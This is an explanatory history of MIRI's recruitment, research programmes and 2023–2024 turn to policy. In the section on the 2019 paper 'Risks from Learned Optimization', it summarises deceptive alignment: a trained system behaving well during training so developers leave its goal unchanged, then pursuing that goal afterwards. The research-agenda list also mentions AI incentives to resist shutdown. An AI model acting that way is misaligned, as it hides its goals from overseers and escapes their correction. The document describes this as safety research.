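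Only the first programme has a published count of hires. By August 2016, MIRI had hired three of the 2015 fellows as researchers, one full-time and two part-time. It did not name them, but the full-time researcher was probably Scott Garrabrant. Two other researchers, most likely Jessica Taylor and Andrew Critch, had already agreed to join by mid-July 2015, and Garrabrant is the only other full-time researcher known to have joined between then and the count. He had attended a MIRI workshop in May 2015, before the fellowship.

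A shortage of money and staff may have limited how many participants MIRI hired. A mathematician who defended the programme in the discussion of CFAR's review said that it had produced two first-rate researchers for MIRI, and that with more funding and staff MIRI could have hired several others who were willing to join. The mathematician thought that spending less than $100,000 to get even a few such people into full-time safety research was extremely effective, and had heard from rich AI companies that they could not find suitable people for their own safety teams.

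The funder Open Philanthropy, which had doubts about CFAR's management, also understood that the 2015 programme had been "relatively successful at recruiting staff for MIRI". There seems to be no full count of how many fellows from the 2015–2019 programmes MIRI hired, so it is impossible to say whether the later programmes, which had more applicants to choose from, did better than the first.

### Internships in 2018

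Internships let MIRI observe someone's work for much longer. MIRI had taken interns before 2018, including Max Harms, who helped build RL-Teacher, an open-source tool for training AI systems with human feedback, during an engineering internship. In 2018 MIRI ran a ten-week programme for six interns from June to August, and took three more later in the year. The nine interns stayed for about two and a half months on average, or nearly two person-years in total.

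The six summer interns also attended the fellows programme, then pursued their own research, mostly on "tiling agents", MIRI's name for the problem of trusting a successor. Some looked for a solution for agents that maximise expected utility. Others worked on Abram Demski's approach to decision theory, which starts from the complete class theorems. These show, roughly, that a decision rule amounts to maximising expected utility under some set of probabilities if no alternative is at least as good in every case and better in some.

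At a weekend workshop in August, the interns discussed open problems with interns from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at UC Berkeley. Seven participants came from MIRI and five from CHAI (CHAI, 2018).

MIRI's review of its 2018 research lists six posts by Alex Appel, who was both an intern and a contractor, and two by Alex Mennen, also an intern. MIRI described one of Appel's posts as incremental progress on how an agent can learn what would have happened if it had acted differently. Another intern, Alex Zhu, helped Tsvi Benson-Tilsen run a retreat on AI safety for students and alumni of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

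MIRI was interested in hiring three of the nine interns, and by May 2019 it had made formal offers to two of them. It hoped at least one would join by the end of the year. Internships were also a step between AIRCS, MIRI's workshops for computer scientists, and a job. Four people from the 2018 workshops became interns.

MIRI had raised interns' pay to compete with their other options, particularly for those with engineering skills. Its review lists about $170,000 for internships among the reasons it spent more in 2018 than it had projected. That figure may cover only the spending above the original plan, so dividing it by nine would not give a reliable cost per intern.

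### An intern's paper: "Risks from Learned Optimization"

The best-known work from these internships is "Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems" (2019). Its lead author, Evan Hubinger, was a research intern at MIRI. His co-authors were Chris van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik, Joar Skalse and Scott Garrabrant.

The paper is about a risk in how developers train AI systems. They adjust a system until it scores well on some objective, such as getting through mazes. The trained system may itself be an optimiser, which searches through possible actions for those that best serve a goal of its own. Training selects for good scores, so this goal need not match the developers' objective, as long as it leads to the same behaviour during training. If every training maze had a green door at its exit, for instance, a system that had learned to look for green doors would get a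 perfect score, but it would fail in a maze with a green door somewhere else.

The paper calls the problem of making the system's goal match the training objective "inner alignment". It also describes a more dangerous case, in which a system that understands it is in training behaves well so that its developers will not change its goal, then pursues that goal after training.

MIRI classed this work under subsystem alignment, the problem of ensuring that the parts of an AI system do not work against the whole. At the start of 2018, Garrabrant had predicted how much progress MIRI would make in each of five research categories. MIRI's published work met his prediction in two categories, including subsystem alignment, and fell short in the other three. MIRI said that the paper by Hubinger and his co-authors reflected most of the year's progress on subsystem alignment. However, Garrabrant had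 predicted only "weak-to-modest" progress there, and the assessment left out research that MIRI kept private.

Hubinger wrote the paper with Garrabrant, who led MIRI's agent foundations research, and three collaborators from outside MIRI. They were still releasing it in instalments on the AI Alignment Forum in May 2019, nine months after the summer programme ended. MIRI had seen Hubinger help turn a loosely defined problem from its agenda into one that other researchers could work on, and it later hired him.

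## Hiring software engineers, 2017–2019

In May 2016, MIRI (2016) announced a second research agenda, on machine learning, alongside its agenda on agent foundations. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following rules people wrote. Jessica Taylor led the new agenda. She, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, half of the team, planned to spend most of their time on it for at least a year.

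### The machine-learning agenda

The older agenda made no assumption about whether AGI would resemble the AI of the day. Taylor asked what would follow if it did. Deep learning, which trains large networks of simple connected units, had recently shown how much fairly simple methods could do. Her group concentrated on AI that carries out limited tasks for people, and chose eight problems:

- noticing when the training examples do not settle a new case (if every photo of a tank has clouds and every other photo has sun, a system should ask about a tank in sunshine)
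- getting a system to report what a person needs to know to judge its work, such as whether a story is plagiarised
- imitating people safely at open-ended tasks, such as answering questions
- producing new examples of something without extreme cases, such as burritos that are tiny because tiny ones are cheap
- giving a system goals about the world itself, so that it gains nothing by fooling its own sensors
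- avoiding large side effects, such as demolishing the neighbours' houses for materials when asked to build one
- limiting how hard a system tries
- removing any incentive to gather resources or resist being shut down

MIRI expected this work to suit collaboration with machine-learning researchers better than its work on logic did, and it planned to hire for the new work. In its August strategy update, MIRI (2016) gave the agenda about half of its research effort. In October, staff answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good they can. MIRI (2016) said there that two hires were already agreed and that it hoped to make the next couple on the machine-learning side. It wanted 13 to 17 researchers in the medium term.

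These posts would have required more than knowledge of machine learning. Taylor still wanted people who could turn part of a difficult philosophical problem into mathematics. Soares added that the ideal researcher has their own view of what solving the whole alignment problem would take. MIRI had already found this research taste scarce among mathematicians, and now hoped to find it in people with a second specialism.

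The plan came to little. Soares scored each research area's progress from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable), and for 2016 he had predicted a 3 in both of the areas the agenda mainly covered. According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), they got a 1 and a 2. The programme was only months old then, but it soon lost its leader and one of its two other main researchers, and could hardly have continued unchanged. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reported that Taylor and LaVictoire had left, and that research priorities had shifted somewhat with the changes in the team. Ryan Carey is the only researcher MIRI is known to have hired specifically for the agenda. By December, MIRI was treating most of the agenda's problems as belonging to one part of agent foundations.

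### The first adverts for engineers

In April 2017, MIRI said its senior staff now thought AGI was likely to come sooner than they had believed. It planned to explore some new research directions, keeping the results private at least until late that year, and had started looking for software engineers to build and test ideas quickly.

MIRI first looked for software engineers through paid internships of two to three months. *Software Engineer Internship / Staff Openings* (2017) said MIRI would try out many more people than it expected to keep. Interns would start by reproducing recent machine-learning papers and running coding experiments, and those who did well would go on to test ideas about alignment. Applicants did not need machine-learning experience, but they had to know the basic ideas of alignment and accept pay below the market rate. MIRI also advertised, in *ML Living Library Opening*,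 for someone to keep up with the machine-learning literature and answer colleagues' questions, including why an engineer's neural network was not working.

By December, MIRI was looking mainly for experienced engineers who could start full-time, rather than interns. MIRI (2017) set a goal of adding about ten research staff over the next two years, most of them software engineers. It also announced its first engineers, Jesse Liptrap and Nick Tarleton. Liptrap had worked at Google for four years and had a doctorate in mathematics. Tarleton had been lead architect at Quixey, LaVictoire's former company, and had attended MIRI's first summer fellows programme in 2015.

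### What the engineers were to build

MIRI's fullest public account of the new work was *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (Soares 2018), published in November 2018. Soares signed it, though several colleagues wrote parts of it. The research directions came from separate ideas by Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein. Fallenstein had started work on a precursor about three years earlier, when nobody at MIRI knew whether her intuitions would prove right.

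The most ambitious aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method behind modern machine learning. A neural network contains a huge number of adjustable values. Gradient descent measures the network's error on some examples, works out how a small change to each value would affect that error, and adjusts all the values slightly to reduce it. Repeating this many times can produce a very capable system, but nothing in the procedure makes the system understandable to people. Soares thought that AGI built on similar principles would be too opaque to align in practice, even if researchers made great progress on the reliability of such systems.

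MIRI wanted a method of optimisation that would be as widely applicable as gradient descent but transparent and easier to align from the start, even if it was slower or harder to use. It also looked for parts of thinking that could be made transparent without going back to the explicit symbols and rules of older AI. And it wanted to run experiments on deeper alignment problems than researchers had yet put into a computer environment.

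MIRI wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematically minded programmers. Every expression in Haskell has a type, such as "whole number" or "list of names". Before a program runs, a compiler checks that the types fit together, and it rejects a program that tries to add a number to a name. In more powerful type systems, a type can express a more exact requirement, such as that a sorting routine always returns its list in order. A program that passes the check is then in effect a proof that the requirement is met. Type theory is the mathematics behind such systems, and MIRI had already advertised for a type theorist in 2016. The engineers it wanted would be doing programming closely related to mathematical proof.

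MIRI withheld the technical details under its new rule that results stay internal by default. Soares did mention that, while working on the new directions, he had come across a solution to the original version of the problem of trusting a successor. He promised a paper on it, though he was not putting much time into writing papers. He also conceded that most people outside MIRI would probably see the new directions as academic work of no practical interest.

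### Deconfusion

According to Soares, the new directions and agent foundations had the same purpose, which he called deconfusion. He defined it as making it possible to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

Soares used infinity as his example. If eight plus infinity is still infinity, subtracting infinity from both sides seems to show that eight is zero. By his account, neither he at ten nor the best mathematicians of 1700 had a coherent way to think about such questions. At twenty he could think about infinity clearly, although he was a worse mathematician than they were, because he had been taught the right concepts, which others had worked out since 1700.

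Soares believed that AI researchers were in a similar state about alignment. A program that plays Go won't take over the world, partly because it reasons only about a board. Some of the dangers seem to begin when a system reasons about the real world, but Soares could not say exactly what that means. A hunter-gatherer who thinks the forest is full of spirits is still reasoning about the real world, while a chess program with a perfect model of its board is not. He thought researchers would need concepts precise enough to explain such differences before they could reliably direct a very powerful system at a chosen task.

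MIRI could regard logical induction as progress, even though nobody could use the algorithm, because it left MIRI's researchers less confused about one basic question. Anna Salamon of CFAR, who also sat on MIRI's board, said that without the concept of deconfusion MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane".

Progress towards such a goal is hard to check, because a researcher may feel less confused and still be wrong. Soares acknowledged that the case for MIRI's progress rested mostly on abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding made possible.

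### Why research taste seemed to matter less

Soares wrote that until then, MIRI had known how to speed up its research only by adding an unusual kind of mathematician. It now believed it could efficiently turn the work of excellent engineers from many backgrounds into research progress.

MIRI hired engineers because its new work let them test researchers' ideas. A researcher with an intuition about how to make an optimiser transparent, for example, could ask an engineer to build a small system to test it. The result would suggest what to try next, and good infrastructure would make each round quicker. The engineer did not have to find the problem. MIRI had said in 2017 that it no longer looked only for researchers who could work very independently, and that this made hiring considerably easier.

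Soares also thought the next steps were clearer in the new work than in agent foundations. MIRI had previously needed recruits whose research taste was extremely close to its own. It could now relax that requirement "somewhat", though he still wanted people who were scientifically innovative and fairly close in taste. He warned that anyone who found logical induction unexciting would probably not be excited by the new work either.

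Engineers would also get clearer feedback, since they could see whether a program passed the type checker. But a type checker can confirm only that a program fits its types, not that the types describe anything important about AGI or that an experiment tests the intuition behind it. Those judgements fell mainly to the few people who had thought of the research directions. MIRI could hire more engineers without finding more people like Soares or Fallenstein, but if the directions were badly chosen, extra engineers would only have sped up work on them.

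### The new profile

Soares asked for people who "natively think in math or code", cared about quickly becoming less confused about alignment, and were generally capable, by which he meant about as capable as a very good programmer at Google. Applicants didn't need a doctorate, a background in machine learning or research experience.

A year earlier MIRI had particularly wanted engineers with machine-learning experience. Dropping that preference made sense for a team looking for an alternative to current machine learning, and it meant MIRI didn't have to outbid technology companies for the same specialists. The pool was still narrower than it looked, because recruits had to live in Berkeley to work on the projects MIRI found most exciting. MIRI (2019) added that the work benefited from experience with functional programming, the style Haskell is built for, and with type systems that can express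 precise guarantees about a program. Most good programmers have little experience with either.

MIRI kept hiring for agent foundations, but much more slowly and by a separate route. MIRI (2018) advised mathematicians to start by discussing alignment problems on LessWrong or the AI Alignment Forum, or in a local study group. MIRI then generally hired people it had got to know there, on visits, or at events such as the summer fellows programme.

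### From application to offer

Buck Shlegeris, a computer scientist at MIRI, was the main contact for engineers. Blake Borgeson, an entrepreneur who had given MIRI $300,000 in 2016 and later joined its board, helped with technical recruiting, and Colm Ó Riain became MIRI's head of growth. The usual route had five steps, though some people skipped one or more of them:

1. A programmer applied to MIRI or to one of its workshops, or a friend put their name forward.
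2. Shlegeris talked to them, answered their questions and interviewed them.
3. If he thought they were probably above MIRI's technical bar, he could invite them to an AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) workshop.
4. Promising participants came to work at MIRI for some months, as interns or on a job trial.
5. MIRI offered some of them a permanent job.

MIRI and CFAR ran the AIRCS workshops from February 2018. Each lasted four and a half days, and MIRI paid all the participants' expenses. Staff presented the case that AI is dangerous, taught some of CFAR's reasoning techniques, and introduced the research of MIRI and other safety teams. Later workshops had about 15 participants, few enough for many one-to-one conversations. CFAR had tried something similar without MIRI's help in September 2016, when it added a day on alignment to an ordinary workshop for 23 people.

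An interview can show whether someone is a good programmer, but MIRI had said in 2017 that it also looked for "value alignment", meaning roughly that a recruit shared its purpose. That takes longer to judge. Few programmers would have thought much about AI risk before they came. Soares wrote that many people found MIRI's outlook weird or wrong at first, but that some came to agree with it after months or years of exposure. He recognised the danger in this, and told readers to expose themselves to MIRI's ideas only if they thought they would change their minds because the ideas were right, and "not because we all got tricked". MIRI could use an AIRCS workshop to see who was open to its arguments, but the workshop was less suited to judging whether someone who resisted them had good reasons.

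One such disagreement appears in *AIRCS Workshop*, an account by a participant named Arthur, who hoped to get a job at MIRI but did not. He said openly that most of the discussions were too abstract for him to say anything concrete without seeing how people would implement the ideas. A MIRI staff member told him that his questions meant he did not really understand the risks. Another past AIRCS participant replied that Arthur seemed to have understood the arguments rather well, that they had left their own workshop just as confused, and that not hiring him was MIRI's loss.

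Good engineers ask how something would be implemented, and MIRI was hiring engineers to turn vague intuitions into working software. If staff often treated such questions as a sign of misunderstanding, they risked turning away people with the habit they needed. The staff member may have been right about Arthur, though, and one account is not enough to establish how often this happened.

Arthur also found it hard to be a guest and a candidate at once. On the last night, by the fire, the recruiter talked about how much he liked meeting interesting people through recruiting and how hard they were to find. Arthur still had no answer about his own application, and found this extremely awkward. He supposed that staff did not want to tell a stranger in their building that he had been rejected. The recruiter replied that he had just needed to talk to his colleagues before deciding. According to another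 reply, job applications are perhaps always a bit awkward, and attempts to make this one less so had slowly improved it.

The awkwardness could also have made the workshops less informative. Participants who wanted a job had a reason to hide their doubts about MIRI's views, and those doubts were among the things MIRI most needed to hear. Arthur accepted that AIRCS had other purposes, since many participants were not seeking a job at MIRI and the organisers hoped that some would work on AI safety elsewhere.

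### What the workshops produced

MIRI held eight AIRCS workshops in 2018. By May 2019, one participant had joined the staff full-time and four had taken internships. MIRI thought about ten more had good prospects of joining within a year, and several had gone to other safety organisations. If these workshops were as large as the later ones, they had about 120 participants, so fewer than one in a hundred had joined full-time. By comparison, MIRI had hired two of the 35 participants in its 2013 workshops within a few months.

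The comparison is a little unfair to AIRCS. One of those two had been working on MIRI's problems since before the first 2013 workshop, while AIRCS was for people new to the subject, who might need an internship or more study before joining. By December 2019, after eight more workshops, MIRI said most of its hires and job trials came through AIRCS. But few of the ten promising participants can have joined by then, because the research team had grown by only five since the May report.

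### Retraining, pay and Edward Kmett

Some programmers were interested in alignment but could not afford to stop working to study it. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $150,000 to pay a few highly skilled people for three to six months of retraining, with guidance from MIRI. In 2018 MIRI spent $54,000 of this on grants to two people. One of them, Carroll Wainwright, became a research scientist at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and other groups together on AI policy. This move fit the programme's stated aim of getting people into alignment and related work, but MIRI did not gain an engineer from it.

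MIRI also became much more generous with pay. In late 2016, it still described itself as "fairly funding-constrained" (MIRI, 2016). In 2017, a donor who had invested in the cryptocurrency Ethereum gave it $1.01 million, and its December fundraiser brought in about $2.5 million, according to MIRI (2017). It had needed only $850,000 of that to carry out its two-year growth plan. In April 2017 it had told engineers to expect less than the market rate, but by December it was generally willing to pay excellent applicants whatever they needed to work there. In 2018 it raised the pay of some existing staff who had been earning well below the market rate.

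MIRI's best-known recruit was Edward Kmett, a prominent Haskell developer, who joined in November 2018. MIRI hired him largely to continue the work he already wanted to do, improving programming languages that are both highly reliable and fast. Soares called this goal very ambitious and thought the world would be somewhat better off with efficient languages in which people could prove strong guarantees about their programs. Kmett moved to Berkeley in 2019, where he contributed to the engineering projects and helped keep them practical. He also helped MIRI recruit through his contacts among Haskell programmers and type theorists, whom it would have struggled to reach through its own circle.

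### Hires and spending

Progress towards the goal of ten was slow at first. By November 2018, MIRI had added two people, not counting Kmett, and still thought ten was achievable though ambitious. By May 2019 it had added three, Ben Weinstein-Raun, James Payor and Kmett, and expected to finish the year with six to eight. In December 2019 it reported being "up eight research staff", one of them on a six-month trial. A ninth, Seraphina Nix, was due to join in February and would bring the research team to 20.

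MIRI did not say whether it had subtracted people who left, but its other figures suggest that it had, or that few had left. The team had 20 members with Nix and 19 without her, so a net increase of eight would mean it had 11 at the end of 2017. That roughly fits MIRI's claim to have doubled the team. If several people had left and MIRI had counted only arrivals, the team would have started larger and could not have come close to doubling. Yudkowsky, Soares, Fallenstein, Scott Garrabrant, the four researchers who joined in 2017, and the first two engineers add up to ten known members, which is also close to 11.

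MIRI therefore came close to its target, but it is less clear that it found the kind of people it had described. Of the hires it named in December 2019, Jeremy Schlatter, a software engineer who had worked at Google and OpenAI, fitted the profile best. Rafe Kennedy had worked at a data science company but came to MIRI from independent research on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). Evan Hubinger had been an intern and had his own research plan for inner alignment. Nix was finishing a mathematics degree and had already done research in physics and machine learning. At least two of the four had been working on AI or other existential risks before MIRI hired them, so MIRI was still recruiting partly from people already committed to the subject.

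Spending grew much faster than the team.

| Year | Forecast in December 2017 | Actual spending | Research staff added since the end of 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $1.9M | $2.1M | – |
| 2018 | $2.8M | $3.75M | 3 |
| 2019 | $3.5M | About $6M | 8 |

MIRI expected to spend $6.3 million over 2018 and 2019 if it hired ten people, but it spent about $9.75 million and added eight. Its yearly spending nearly tripled from 2017 to 2019, while the research team grew by about three-quarters.

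Dividing the extra spending by the eight recruits would overstate the cost of each one. About $300,000 of the 2018 total went on securing, renovating and fitting out a larger office, and MIRI had chosen to spend more because donors gave more than it expected. The AIRCS workshops were among the largest extra costs that year, but MIRI gave no separate figure for them, and other organisations also benefited from them.

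By the end of 2019 there was also reason to doubt that a shortage of engineers was holding the research back. MIRI described its progress in 2018 as steady but significantly slower than it would have liked, partly because of the usual difficulties of developing software. Progress in 2019 was again slower than expected. Soares felt less confused every week, but he had hoped for more exciting results and was disappointed by how much time he had spent clearing up his own confusions and strengthening his frameworks. Engineers who could build experiments for him could not easily do that thinking for him.

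MIRI said it was looking for the bottlenecks in its research, and remained confident that more staff would speed the research up. It planned to hold ten AIRCS workshops in 2020, spend about $6.8 million that year, and add around ten more researchers and engineers by the end of 2021.

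## The end of research hiring and the turn to policy, 2020–2026

At the start of 2020, MIRI expected to keep growing at the pace of the previous two years and was considering a shorter version of the summer fellows programme. It held only one of the ten AIRCS workshops it had planned for the year.

That workshop and an ordinary CFAR workshop both took place at the start of the year, according to CFAR's *December Newsletter*. At the beginning of March, CFAR cancelled all in-person workshops for the rest of the year, including one due to start within a week, mainly to give people time to prepare for COVID-19. On the AIRCS application form, *Apply*, the organisers now said they would be in touch once the pandemic had died down.

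As of 2023, MIRI was not planning any more of these workshops, according to *AI Risk for Computer Scientists*, its web page for the series. The pandemic explains why MIRI lost its main source of engineers in 2020, but not why it didn't restart the workshops afterwards. By the time they could have resumed, MIRI had given up on the project for which it had most wanted engineers.

### The failure of the main project

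In March 2020 MIRI moved most of its operations to more rural areas. Many of its researchers spent the year living and working together in quarantine groups, and they were surprised by how much this helped. They got feedback on their ideas sooner, ran more experiments that could settle disagreements, and changed direction more often. The biggest change was away from the research MIRI had begun in 2017.

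MIRI had been looking for an alternative to gradient descent that would make AI easier to align. In December 2020, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work (MIRI, 2020).

Soares did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem, or the theory behind the project. The difference would matter to a recruiter, since better engineers might have fixed poor execution but could have done little about a wrong theory.

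Soares also gave a reason to stop that applied even if the project was sound. He thought that alignment researchers had to finish their work before AGI arrived, and that the project was moving too slowly to meet that deadline. If a line of research needs thirty years and AGI is fifteen years away, for example, researchers do better to look for something faster, even if it is less likely to succeed.

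Soares had changed his mind quickly. In December 2019 he still expected more exciting results "before too long". He had judged progress partly by whether he felt less confused each week, which was evidently a poor way to predict when results would come.

After the decision, some of the project's staff left MIRI because it was moving away from work that particularly suited them. Others tried to rescue the 2017 research, since many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in its theory. A third group turned to new experiments. MIRI gave no names or numbers for these groups, though it later said that its team had been at its largest in 2020.

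MIRI also had no replacement project to recruit for. It was considering three possibilities, which it could combine:

- housing several different approaches to alignment, whose researchers would exchange ideas
- committing to one entirely new approach, if it could find one with a real chance of success
- carrying ideas from the 2017 research into later plans in a different form

MIRI's research leaders remained pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals they had seen and expected their own next work to look unlike the approaches popular elsewhere, so they had little reason to hire people to work on other groups' ideas. A recruiter at the end of 2020 could not have told a candidate what the work would be, and perhaps not where it would be, because MIRI was also thinking of leaving Berkeley.

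MIRI's mathematical research continued, and it produced both of the public results from 2020 that MIRI found most interesting. One was Scott Garrabrant's work on "Cartesian frames". The usual model of an agent assumes a fixed boundary between the agent and its environment, with fixed channels for perception and action. Garrabrant treated that boundary as dependent on how one chooses to divide up a situation, which let him ask when one part of an agent counts as an agent itself.

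The other result was "infra-Bayesianism", by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, a 2018 MIRI intern. A standard Bayesian reasoner starts with a list of hypotheses about the world and shifts its confidence among them as evidence comes in. This works best if the truth is on the list. Kosoy and Appel studied reasoners whose list may not include the truth, as happens with any agent too small to hold a full description of its world.

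Evan Hubinger, whom MIRI had hired in 2019, wrote a comparison of 11 proposals for building safe AI using methods close to those of the time. He also mentored two newcomers to the field. After the main project ended, MIRI still had several productive researchers, but most of them worked on their own ideas and had little need for a team of engineers.

### Two years without a growth plan

In 2021 and 2022, MIRI looked for better plans while supporting agent foundations and the 2017 research on a smaller scale. Its staff also held long discussions with others working on AI risk and published more of their views, which were bleak. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out through hard work alone, although he thought people should prepare for an unexpected breakthrough.

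MIRI still met promising researchers and engineers, but it often sent them elsewhere. Its own research had become narrow and unusual, and unlike in 2018, it had few roles where an excellent but otherwise ordinary engineer would be useful. When a candidate did not clearly fit this research, MIRI often encouraged them to apply to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that runs alignment experiments. MIRI also helped set up a shared workspace for AI safety organisations, including Redwood.

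Lack of money did not force this change. In December 2020 MIRI called its funding situation good. It had received about $6.4 million that year, including $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy. That was less than the roughly $7.4 million it then expected to spend, but it chose to skip a winter fundraiser and wait until it had firmer plans to show donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of work on AI risk, had just awarded it a further $563,000.

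MIRI (2024) put its yearly spending from 2019 to 2023 at between $5.4 million and $7.7 million. Spending was highest in 2020, the year MIRI gave up on its main project, and lowest in 2022, after it had scaled back. This suggests that the research did not shrink for lack of money, which would probably have caused a sharp fall in spending or an appeal to donors first.

| Year | Spending | Staffing |
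|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About $6M | Research team growing, with ten more hires planned |
| 2020 | $7.7M, the highest of the period | Team at its largest; main project abandoned in December |
| 2022 | $5.4M, the lowest of the period | Research scaled back |
| 2024 | $5.6M (projected) | Agent foundations team leaves; communications and governance teams grow |
| 2025 | About $7.1M (estimated) | Book launch and governance work |
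| 2026 | About $8M (median projection) | More hiring planned for the new teams |

MIRI expected to have $16 million in reserve by the end of 2024, enough for just over two years. In December 2019, while still recruiting hard, it was aiming for reserves that would last 15 to 18 months.

These figures partly reflect the scaling back itself, which made the money last longer. Large donations in 2020 and 2021 and good investment returns in 2024 also helped. If MIRI had hired ten more researchers as planned, it would probably have had to ask donors for more. It had raised money for growth before, though, and in 2020 it had a major funder and no urgent need for money, but no research plan that its leaders believed in.

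### The argument for turning to policy

MIRI changed its strategy in 2023 and explained the change publicly early the next year. According to the *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024), MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time.

MIRI reached the first judgement by comparing the pace of alignment research with that of AI. It thought that its own research and that of others had made little of the progress needed. Meanwhile GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, were more capable than some of its staff had expected. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate of the time until AGI was nine years. The mean was 14.6 years, raised by one estimate of 52.

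A nine-year horizon weakens the case for recruiting researchers. MIRI said in 2013 that its kind of research benefited from several years of specialising. Finding people who could do the work would also take time, as would getting their results to whoever was building AGI. A mathematician who began studying the problems in 2023 might become useful only after much of the nine years had passed.

Soares and Yudkowsky went further, believing that people at their present level of intelligence should not attempt to align smarter-than-human AI. They preferred that humanity first find a way to make people smarter, for instance by running human minds on computers, and leave alignment to those smarter people. Others at MIRI had varying degrees of hope in this plan. For anyone who accepted it, hiring today's best mathematicians would at most produce early work for those smarter people to build on.

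MIRI's second judgement, about governments, drew on how people had reacted to AI risk since ChatGPT's release. In early 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for a worldwide halt to large training runs. The article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week, and a reporter asked about the subject at a White House briefing. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent machine learning researchers, also spoke publicly about the danger. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind then signed a one-sentence statement that treated extinction from AI as a risk on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war.

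In December 2023, Malo Bourgon, who had moved from chief operating officer to chief executive that year, was one of sixteen people invited to a US Senate forum on the worst risks from AI. The Senate majority leader opened the forum by asking each of them how likely AI was to cause doomsday, which nobody at MIRI would have predicted at the start of the year.

MIRI still thought that policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but it considered every other plan it knew of even less likely to. Its main aim became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. If governments would not go that far, it wanted them at least to build an "off switch", meaning the legal powers and technical means to stop dangerous AI development later.

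Much of the evidence for the second judgement showed only that people were paying attention. Millions of people can read an article, and senators can ask good questions, without any government moving closer to a treaty. MIRI recognised this but argued that early work could still help if a smaller AI disaster later made politicians want to act.

The first judgement is more open to dispute because it depends on MIRI's low opinion of everyone else's alignment research. MIRI thought most of the field was working on questions that didn't address the main difficulty, or was assuming it away. A researcher who thought one of those approaches might work would have had good reason to keep hiring for it in 2023, even with the same nine-year estimate.

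One MIRI staff member disagreed with the new priorities in a note to the announcement. The staff member accepted that MIRI could help push for regulation in the short term, but thought that over a longer period it was best at research. They wanted MIRI to hire more people for experimental research and to work on technical questions that regulators needed answered, such as how to measure whether an AI system is safe. They also expected more from persuading AI companies and the scientific community than from seeking major regulation within three years.

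Readers raised practical objections. One asked whether staff MIRI had recruited for their technical knowledge and hopes of solving alignment could switch to policy and public communication, which call for very different skills. Another expected the change to do net harm, because MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from technical research.

MIRI dealt with the skills problem largely by hiring new people. The other worry is harder to assess but has some force. MIRI had spent a decade telling talented people that alignment was the most important problem they could work on, and it was now telling the public that such work would almost certainly come too late.

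### Parting with the agent foundations team

In early 2024 MIRI said that under its new strategy it would give policy and communication a higher priority while continuing its alignment programmes and even expanding the research team. But in its June newsletter, it announced that the agent foundations team, which did mathematical research and included Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to continue as independent researchers.

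Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and sponsored it within MIRI. According to the newsletter, they had grown more pessimistic that this kind of work would produce significant results in the time available, and had moved on to other priorities. MIRI praised the team's work as a true attempt at one of humanity's most important problems.

MIRI's senior leaders had considered keeping a connection with the team by giving it a different research focus or by making it an independent group under MIRI's "fiscal sponsorship". In that arrangement, a nonprofit handles the money and legal formalities of a project that raises its own funds. MIRI already sponsored AI Impacts, a group that studies the likely course and effects of AI.

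The first option would have been a poor fit because MIRI had chosen these researchers for their own judgement about which problems mattered, and such people are hard to redirect. In 2019 it had described its mathematical research as following each person's own view of the problem. The second option is harder to rule out. The team would have had to find its own donors, so sponsorship might have required little from MIRI beyond administration. MIRI said only that parting ways "made the most sense".

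Abram Demski, a team member who had worked on MIRI's problems since the 2013 workshops, described the same events more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024), writing that MIRI had "eliminated" the team as part of its change of strategy. He had lost much of his research time in the first half of the year to the discussions that led to the decision, and then to applying for grants and jobs. By August he had been out of work for a little over a month and had not yet found funding.

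The two accounts agree on the main facts. MIRI described a parting between colleagues after a careful review, while Demski described losing his job after losing months to the review. Both descriptions can be true, but MIRI's leaves out how the review disrupted Demski's research. For half a year, one of the few people MIRI had judged able to do this research spent much of his time on the question of whether he would be allowed to continue.

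Demski planned to continue working on agent foundations, which several people inside and outside MIRI had told him seemed better than switching to something else. His main subject remained "tiling agents", the problem of trusting a successor. He also asked readers to support him through Patreon, a website for regular donations. One reader pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters to earn a salary, even if they all gave at the highest level he had first offered.

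He had also come to doubt the value of secret research, which MIRI had made its default in 2018. He accepted that some work should stay private, mainly work that could make AI more dangerous. But he felt somewhat burned out by secrecy and found it hard to see how highly secret work could do any good. He had never understood what people at MIRI assumed would happen if they discovered something good enough.

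Demski also believed that secrecy slowed research considerably by cutting researchers off from feedback, though some at MIRI disagreed. This was his impression, and he couldn't compare secret and public versions of the same project, but he had done both kinds of work at MIRI. He planned to make his future research more open, including some of his research calls.

### Is a pause worth having without research?

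A commenter on the June newsletter objected that MIRI's decision seemed inconsistent with its new aim. The commenter argued that a pause in AI development is valuable because it gives people time, most obviously to solve the problems that make AI dangerous, and wondered why MIRI would not at least act as fiscal sponsor for research that someone would need to do during a pause. Even if smarter people took over later, the commenter added, they would presumably want as much earlier work as possible to build on.

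Someone from MIRI replied that it still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more. Its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves, though the person who replied thought it good that the work existed. MIRI was open both to alignment projects that would be valuable if a pause happened and to ones that would be valuable without a pause. It would take on a project if the work looked promising and suited MIRI, or if nobody else was likely to do it.

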